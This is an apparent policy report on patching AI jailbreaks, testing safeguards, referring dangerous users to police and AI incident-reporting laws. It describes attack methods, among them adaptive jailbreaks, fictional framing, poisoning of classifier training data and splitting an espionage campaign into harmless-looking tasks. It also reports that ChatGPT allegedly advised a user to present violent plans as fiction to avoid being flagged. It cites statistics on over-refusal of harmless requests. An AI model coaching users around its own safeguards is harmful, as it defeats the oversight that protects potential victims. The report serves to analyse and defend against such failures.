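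The safeguards may still have improved. AISI's testers also gained experience and, for GPT-5.6, had detailed inside information. If attackers and safeguards improve at the same rate, the time to a jailbreak stays constant. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) described attackers and defenders as evolving together in this way. He also attributed the gains in safety to engineering investment rather than to smarter models, so a developer that stops investing should expect to fall behind.

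OpenAI's own search shows that a jailbreak can be harder to find without making the model less capable. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found, compared with 83.6% without it.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, which apply the same transformation to every request, almost never worked. Most of the other successes came from attacks that adjusted after each failure. Patches therefore seem to hold well against people who copy a known trick, including the novices in Anthropic's threat model, but much less well against skilled people who keep experimenting. The protection against novices lasts only until a skilled person publishes a new trick.

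### Why old attacks flatter a patch

Suppose the bakery collects 100 transcripts in which customers used a play to get a recipe, and its new classifier blocks 99 of them. The customers wrote those plays when plays still worked, so they had no reason to try anything else. Once plays stop working, they will try letters, songs and cookery lessons, and keep using whichever one gets through. The bakery measured its 99% block rate only on plays, which these customers will have stopped using.

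Repeated attempts make the problem worse. In Anthropic's experiment with later attacks, the success rate fell from 11% to 0.53% per prompt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six prompts for an even chance of one success at the old rate, and about 130 at the new one. That is an improvement against someone typing by hand, who might lose their account long before the 130th attempt, but a program can send 130 prompts in minutes. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but the attacker can build on it.

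OpenAI's figures for its Astra model need the same caution. The company reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they remain covered. This is a sensible minimum, and it would catch a jailbreak that still works with the same prompts after the developer has marked it resolved. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also ran new rounds of automated attacks to validate the improvement. That is better evidence than the reruns, but the overall refusal rate doesn't show how long someone who knew about the new safeguards would need to defeat them.

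### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives attackers a description of the patch and time to work around it. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, because a secret design may leak and patient attackers can infer much of it. The test should include human attackers as well as programs, since people did better in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. Someone has to check the apparent successes by hand, because AI graders can make mistakes and attacks can fool them.

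Testers should give every attacker the same fixed budget and report how many hours it takes to break the system again. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left attacker effort out, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. A developer that relies on rapid remediation already expects its defences to fail, so it mainly needs to know how much effort breaking them takes.

Suppose ten people each get 40 hours to attack the unpatched system. Eight succeed after 15 hours on average, and two run out of time. Together they spend 200 hours on eight jailbreaks, or 25 hours per jailbreak. Ten similar people then attack the patched system with the same time limit, and three succeed after 20 hours on average. They spend 340 hours in total, or about 113 per jailbreak, so the patch has made the system more than four times as hard to break. Comparing only the successful attackers would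 show a rise from 15 hours to 20, because it leaves out the hours spent by everyone who failed.

The two groups should work at the same time, with attackers randomly assigned to versions. Otherwise the later group may do better simply because attack methods have improved, which also makes AISI's successive results hard to compare.

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate per hour, this result gives 95% confidence that finding one takes at least about 570 hours on average. That is encouraging, but at one jailbreak per 570 hours, 100 people each working ten hours a month could still find one or two a month. An expert with better tools might need far less time than the average participant.

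The attackers also need to test the system that customers use. The Decoder reports that after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's final fix.

### Harmless requests that patches block

Each patch can block a few more harmless requests. A developer may accept that small number each time they approve a patch, without noticing the total. If 20 patches each wrongly block 0.01% of conversations, with no overlap, together they block 0.2%. That is 20,000 conversations a day for a model that handles 10 million.

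OpenAI's results for biology show that developers can reverse this, though sometimes with a small loss of safety. The results measure the models' own refusals, without the separate monitors.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

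GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many of the harmless requests. GPT-5.5 corrected most of this over-refusal with almost no loss of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced it further, but the rate of unsafe answers to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, which OpenAI called a slight regression. These changes came from training whole models rather than patching single jailbreaks, but engineers face the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal when they adjust a classifier.

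Fable 5 is a current example of how far such corrections can go. Anthropic's August 2026 update removed most of the biology fallbacks, but Anthropic said the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The remaining blocks therefore mostly affect the scientists who could benefit most from the model.

More training examples may not help these scientists much, because their work resembles what Anthropic wants to prevent. Making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen they protect against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier could interpret such a request correctly and still be unable to determine whether to allow it.

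Narrowing a classifier can also weaken it against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly more innocent may still be blocked if the classifier has a large safety margin, but might get through if the margin is smaller. Anthropic checked that its narrower classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use biology requests, but its announcement gives no figures for jailbreaks. A developer should repeat its attack tests when it relaxes a patch as well as when it adds one.

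### Attacks on the patching process

*Rapid Poison*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), found that attackers can corrupt the training data of rapid-response classifiers so that the classifiers block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks. Developers therefore need to vet reported attacks, and the variants generated from them, before training on them. They should also test every new classifier on examples that outsiders cannot influence.

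### When no single request is harmful

Some misuse involves no jailbreak, so there is no trick to patch. A customer could ask the bakery's chatbot how much ginger most biscuits contain, which sugar keeps them soft, and how hot the oven should be. The chatbot answers such questions for everyone, but a customer who asks enough of them might reconstruct the secret recipe.

The difficulty is partly logical, because a classifier that sees only the request must treat an adversary and a student the same way when they send exactly the same one. Blocking 90% of the adversary's requests would then mean blocking 90% of the student's. Anthropic warned in its Fable 5 biology announcement that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

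The developer therefore needs information from outside the request, such as the account's earlier conversations. OpenAI has let its monitoring systems use more context for users it considers high-risk, to catch hacking spread over several conversations. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from higher-risk accounts. Neither measure helps much if the adversary has a new account and no suspicious history.

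The scale of the work can also distinguish dangerous activity from routine use. OpenAI lets people use GPT-5.6 to help look for vulnerabilities in code, but its policy prohibits long automated searches and chained attacks on other people's live systems. This makes sense because much of the model's advantage to an attacker comes from automation. An attacker could still do part of the work in small steps under human direction, but would lose the speed that made the model attractive.

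Developers can also use verified access to separate adversaries from students, blocking a whole sensitive topic for the public and opening it to people whose identity and work they have checked. They then have to vet people rather than classify text, and some patches no longer cover the verified customers.

### Copies of the model that a patch misses

A patch protects only the copies of a model that have it installed. Its reach depends on who runs the model and which safeguards are switched on.

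| Copy of the model | Effect of a new classifier | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| On a cloud partner's platform | Works once someone installs it there | Update and test every platform |
| In an exempt customer's account | None if the classifier is off | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Fine-tuned, on the developer's servers | May work, but needs retesting | Retrain the safeguards or withdraw the version |
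| Open-weight | None if the user leaves it out | Make later releases safer |
| Stolen | None | Try to get the copy shut down |

Patches tend to reach cloud partners' platforms late rather than never. If a developer patches its own website on the first day and three partners' platforms on the second, third and eighth, the exposure window lasts eight days. An adversary who knows this will try the slowest platform first. A developer that reports only its own repair time leaves out the partners' delay. Anthropic promised in 2025 to list where its models were deployed, check that it could still provide classifiers, monitoring and rapid response there, and test whether the safeguards performed consistently across its products.

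Anthropic's classifiers don't apply to exempt customers, so it relies on vetting them, requiring them to meet security standards and monitoring what they do. OpenAI's trusted access programmes loosen some restrictions but keep monitoring and still block the most dangerous categories of help. That leaves more safeguards for a patch to improve. A thief who takes over a trusted OpenAI account still faces the remaining blocks, while one who takes over a fully exempt account can get whatever the classifier would have stopped.

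Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's own examples, for instance to match a company's writing style. This can weaken refusals the developer taught the model earlier, including any added to fix a jailbreak. A separate classifier that reads only text can still screen the fine-tuned version. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity is less certain to work, because fine-tuning can change that activity. OpenAI already trains such classifiers separately for each model. AISI warns that access to fine-tuning can introduce weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review the safeguards before the company offers fine-tuning on a model.

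Open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, are much harder to protect. Davies estimated that compromising an open-weight model takes about one-fifteenth of the effort needed for a closed one. A developer could distribute a small patch, such as the one by Arif and colleagues, but only users who want the protection would install it. Stolen models have the same problem, so Anthropic depends on preventing theft.

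The developer of an open-weight model must do most of its safety work before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and removed little else, but that its effect would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An adversary who has the missing data and the skill to use it may be able to restore the ability, though filtering can still stop people who have neither.

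### How long does a patch on a hosted model matter?

Patching a jailbreak matters less once an adversary can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

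Suppose a company releases a hosted model on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches its capabilities on 1 May. A patch that permanently closes a universal jailbreak on 10 January can deny adversaries nearly 16 weeks of help. The same patch on 20 April can deny them 11 days. Either patch only delays a determined adversary who can wait until May to use the open-weight model.

The gap can also be much shorter than four months if another hosted model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's $24 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 shows how weak a competitor's safeguards can be.

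But four months is an average, so some patches will stay useful for longer than others. Open models may catch up on hacking sooner than on biology, particularly if their developers filter the training data. Meanwhile, the hosted model's developer will probably have released a more capable model. If the old jailbreak would also work on that model, the patch still keeps attackers from using abilities that no open model has. This is a strong reason to carry every patch forward, as OpenAI tries to do with its regression tests.

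AISI calls the time before dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare. Defenders can repair software in that time more easily than they can protect people from a new pathogen, so a patch that delays hacking and biological weapons equally may reduce the eventual harm from hacking more.

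## When does a developer report a user to the authorities?

If a customer uses the play trick to ask the bakery's chatbot how to burn down a rival's shop, the owner can patch the chatbot and ban him that evening. But the customer can still turn to another tool, and only the police can find out whether he has been buying petrol.

For most kinds of danger, the law lets developers decide whether to report a user to the police. Their reporting rules matter beyond jailbreaks, because a person may describe a violent plan to a chatbot without trying to get past any safeguard.

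### From an automated flag to the police

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems check users' messages and behaviour for signs of violence. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for more detailed review.

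At OpenAI, investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. A banned user can appeal.

Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts in the company's legal team make the judgement calls about reporting users, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. No judge or outside body reviews a decision not to report someone, and the police usually don't learn that the company considered reporting them.

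Before banning a user, OpenAI has to decide whether they broke its rules, and it can usually tell from the conversation. Reporting someone requires predicting what they will do offline, so a company can be sure enough to ban a user and still have too little evidence to meet its own threshold for calling the police.

### The published thresholds

OpenAI's wording has changed only slightly. Its earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* allowed referrals when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", but ruled them out for self-harm to respect users' privacy. By April 2026 the company still required the threat to be imminent but described its criteria as flexible, since a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

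Anthropic has published less about how it decides whether to report a user. Its 2025 deployment standard mentioned escalation to law enforcement "when appropriate", and its 2025 privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data if it judged this necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Google's privacy policy permits disclosure, within the law, if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect users or the public from harm. Neither policy requires the danger to be imminent, so both companies could report a user earlier than OpenAI's test allows. But such broad wording gives users little idea of what would lead to a report.

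Answering a subpoena or warrant is different from reporting a user, because the demand comes from authorities who already suspect something. The company must comply unless it has grounds to object. In an emergency, officials may ask for data without a court order, and the company can refuse. OpenAI reports on these requests every six months, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives the latest totals.

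| Government requests to OpenAI | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account data, not conversations | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| For conversations and other content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| In an emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, so an official's claim that a case is urgent isn't always enough to obtain data. Requests of every kind roughly doubled or more in the next half-year.

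None of these figures includes the cases OpenAI reports on its own initiative. The company has given one number for those, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users in three months. The figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

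### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. An exception in Section 2702 allows but doesn't require a company to give relevant messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't cover sending the messages to the threatened person, which would need another legal basis.

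Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, and it is unclear whether it covers chatbots. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge found OpenAI had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT". She was deciding whether court documents should stay secret, so her ruling doesn't settle the question for other cases. If the act doesn't apply, OpenAI is freer to report its users, and they lose one of the main legal protections for their conversations.

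American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that learns of apparent material must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible, but it doesn't have to search for such material. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of its referrals about violence. The difference is unsurprising because an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime and software can often match it to a known image, whereas violent text is usually legal and a reviewer has to guess what the writer intends.

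Canadian privacy law for private companies relies on consent, as Mondaq's *OpenAI Investigation Highlights The Need For Privacy Law Reform In Canada* explains. But section 7(3) of the federal act, PIPEDA, includes exceptions that allow a company to report a user without requiring it to. A company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It must then tell the user in writing without delay. A company may also disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone is about to commit.

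Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only likely to happen. "Suspicion" is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". The act doesn't mention chatbots, but a service that stores its users' conversations may well count as hosting. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary already publishes a report under the act, *Transparency Report 2025*, so the company accepts that the act covers at least part of its business.

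EU data protection law limits what a company may report voluntarily. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't in principle claim a "legitimate interest" in collecting and sharing data to fight crime, because fighting crime isn't part of its business. A legal obligation can justify the same disclosure. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it reports European users whose conduct falls well below the Article 18 threshold.

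### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack also injured 27 people.

OpenAI had reviewed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated systems flagged her conversations multiple times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). About a dozen employees then reviewed them, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Some staff urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). The company's leaders decided against it and banned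 the account.

After the shooting, OpenAI said it had considered a referral but found no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company also said it tried to avoid excessive enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

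These are reasonable concerns, but the police had information that OpenAI lacked. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, the police had removed guns from the family's home, which were later returned, and knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems. A report that seemed weak to OpenAI might have seemed much more serious to an officer who knew this. Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

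After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but discovered the account only after her name became public. Mother Jones reports that in her conversations between June 2025 and February 2026, she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms, as well as homemade explosives and fantasies about mass shootings.

Her later conversations may have involved a jailbreak that ChatGPT itself suggested. Global News, citing a Mother Jones investigation, reports that on her first account she discussed an attack on a real shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction and avoid real locations so that the system would "never" flag her again. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the Mother Jones article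 did not describe its sources, though Mother Jones says its reporter reviewed material from the chat history. If the account is accurate, a patch for fictional framing and better detection of returning users would each have addressed part of the problem, but neither would have alerted the police.

### What OpenAI changed

After Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to explain itself, the company's vice president of global policy wrote to him on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She said that several months earlier OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and made its referral criteria more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

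By this account, OpenAI had begun changing its criteria before the shooting. If it had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any such review. A developer that lowers its reporting threshold should re-examine earlier borderline cases if it still has the records, much as it should rerun old jailbreaks after a patch.

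OpenAI's claim that it would now report the account is also hard to test, because the company already knew how the case had ended. Any referral criteria look better when applied to a known killer. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with those of many harmless users and give them all to reviewers who didn't know the case.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in April regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities. In the autumn, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons that could facilitate violence, even if their questions look harmless. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Engadget's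 *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months.

### Canadian authorities and the courts

After meeting OpenAI in February, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said there were "systemic issues" with the company's protocols, The Logic reported. He singled out how OpenAI judged whether a threat was credible and imminent. Owen and Hayes, of McGill University, urged the government to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act.

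British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce records of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal data to generate its answers. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

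Most of the litigation is in California, where OpenAI is based. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits around the beginning of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

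On 21 September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), their eight claims rest on California law and centre on a duty to warn the police, a duty no court has ever applied to an AI company. The province wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that in November the province opposed moving the case to Canada, arguing that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, was in the United States.

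California courts impose a related duty on psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who believes a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats against people who can reasonably be identified. Therapists know their patients and see relatively few of them, whereas OpenAI has only text from hundreds of millions of strangers. But OpenAI's staff had reviewed this user's conversations, which makes the comparison stronger than if nobody at the company had read them.

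Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge who ruled on the Stored Communications Act, also rejected most of OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also relied on the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia privacy law. Corley noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. The provincial government opposed secrecy, and the federal police took no position. She ordered the parties to file the complaints largely unredacted on 8 December, with instructions for making weapons removed, and to negotiate redactions to the full chat records.

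### A referral that led to an arrest

In a 2026 Florida case, a 25-year-old man began discussing his former girlfriend with ChatGPT in March. Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës* reports that his messages turned into threats to rape and kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them and the company told the FBI, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*.

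In May the FBI passed two months of his conversations to the local sheriff's office, where an officer concluded that they showed planning rather than emotional outbursts. The former girlfriend described controlling behaviour, and investigators alleged that he had stalked her with calls and messages. Police arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation instead of prison.

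The case was easier than Tumbler Ridge because he named a victim, a crime and a date, and the police could check his story by talking to her. Even so, about two months passed between his first messages and his arrest. The news reports don't give the date OpenAI contacted the FBI, so it is unclear whether most of the delay was at the company or after the referral.

### When the user is a foreign spy

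In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

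The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm and dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained volume. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after first detecting it.

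Ten days is quick for an investigation, but an agent working at the speed measured on AISI's hardest range could finish many intrusions in that time. Banning accounts during the investigation was therefore more useful than waiting to understand the whole campaign, although it may also have alerted the attackers. The value of the warnings depended on when each victim received one, and Anthropic didn't publish those dates. It also didn't name the victims or the authorities, or release the technical traces other security teams would need to check its claims.

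OpenAI's test of imminent physical harm would fit this kind of case poorly. Anthropic could see in its own records that the attacks were under way, so it didn't have to predict whether its users would act. Police are also unlikely to arrest hackers who work for a foreign government. The most useful people to tell are the victims, who can change their passwords and shut the intruders out, and other developers, whose models the hackers may use next. Incident reports to regulators follow separate rules.

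### Why most referrals can be mistaken

As the earlier monitoring example showed, screening for rare dangers produces many false alarms. A false alarm in that example took five minutes of a reviewer's time, but a mistaken referral to the authorities may send armed police to an innocent person's home.

Suppose 100,000 accounts a year reach a company's reviewers because of violent content, and 50 of these users are planning an attack. The company can choose among three thresholds for reporting users. All the figures are invented for illustration.

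| Threshold | Planners reported | Planners missed | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: reports 90% of planners and 5% of the others | 45 | 5 | 4,998 | 1 in 112 |
| Medium: reports 70% and 0.5% | 35 | 15 | 500 | 1 in 15 |
| High: reports 40% and 0.02% | 20 | 30 | 20 | 1 in 2 |

A report is as likely to be right as wrong only at the high threshold, which misses 30 of the 50 users planning an attack. If just five of the 100,000 users were planning one, only about one in 11 reports would be right even at that threshold.

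The high threshold isn't necessarily the best one. A developer that moves from high to medium identifies 15 more planners and reports 480 more harmless people, or 32 for each additional planner. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting. Moving from medium to low means reporting about 450 more harmless people for each additional planner, which is much harder to justify.

But a report doesn't always prevent an attack. If police stop only a third of the planners they hear about, moving the threshold from high to medium prevents about five more attacks, with 96 mistaken reports for each one prevented. The company can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what the police do with its reports.

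### What referrals cost, and what they can prevent

A referral can help even if the police arrest nobody, because officers can visit the user, check for guns in the house or warn a former partner. The strongest argument for reporting is that the company and the police each have information the other lacks, as they did in Tumbler Ridge. Tracy Vaillancourt, a psychologist at the University of Ottawa quoted by The Straits Times, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult.

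The authorities may also fail to stop an attack despite repeated warnings. The British inquiry at which Fishman testified is examining the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. People had referred the killer to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme, three times before the attack. The inquiry has already found that he "could and should have been" stopped, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Another report from an AI company would have gone into the same system. If companies send thousands of weak reports, officers may take longer to reach the serious ones. A YouTube executive told the inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the site removes would be impractical for this reason.

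Referrals can also discourage people from asking for help. Some people have violent thoughts that frighten them but that they will never act on. If they believe that describing those thoughts to a chatbot could bring the police, they may say nothing, and then nobody can direct them to a doctor or notice if the thoughts become a plan. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it is a good reason to publish a precise threshold for reporting, because people are more likely to speak openly if they know that disturbing thoughts alone won't lead to a report.

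Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement", and said the loss of privacy would affect some people more than others. A classifier might wrongly flag slang or violent song lyrics as threats more often in some communities than in others. Police might also respond more forcefully to the same report in a heavily policed neighbourhood. A company could test its classifier for bias by comparing false alarms across dialects and languages, but it would need information from the police to detect differences in how they respond.

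Compulsory referrals would raise a further problem. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, one critic questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". If the US government required companies to search every conversation, courts might treat the searches as the government's own and exclude evidence found without a warrant. Requiring companies to report only serious threats that employees have already found would avoid much of this difficulty. But it could also give companies a reason to look less carefully, unless the law also set minimum standards for monitoring.

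Companies have options between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI can direct a user to a local crisis line. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April it was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures suit people in distress who have someone to help them. Notifying someone would be dangerous if that person were the intended victim, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her family.

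A medium threshold seems defensible for threats to life, provided that experienced staff decide and the police receive enough of the conversation to judge it for themselves. The case for it would be stronger if companies recorded what happened after each referral. More than 200 referrals in a quarter could mean that OpenAI interrupted many attacks, or that police visited many people who had only written something upsetting. OpenAI's Community Safety Report could help distinguish the two by giving the number of cases reviewed, the number reported and what the police found.

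## What must be reported to governments, and how soon?

OpenAI reported a user when it told the FBI about the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend. A company can also report a failure of its own system, such as a jailbreak. Officials can use that report to judge the danger, warn other companies that may have the same weakness, and check the repair, usually without knowing any user's name.

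If someone uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack, the police need to know about the user and a safety regulator needs to know about the jailbreak. American companies can mostly choose whether to report a threatening user, but several new laws require them to report safety failures, mainly those that have already hurt someone.

### Three states with one definition

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*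 (2026) explains that amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reporting under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins the same day, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

Under all three laws, developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include any of the following:

- Someone gains access to the model's parameters, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
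- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

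| State | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours after concluding, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
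| Illinois | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer has the facts, so it can't gain time by postponing its formal conclusion that an incident occurred. California's law doesn't define "discovering", so a developer there could argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

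Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

### The European deadlines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,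 whichever is higher.

The act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

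| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
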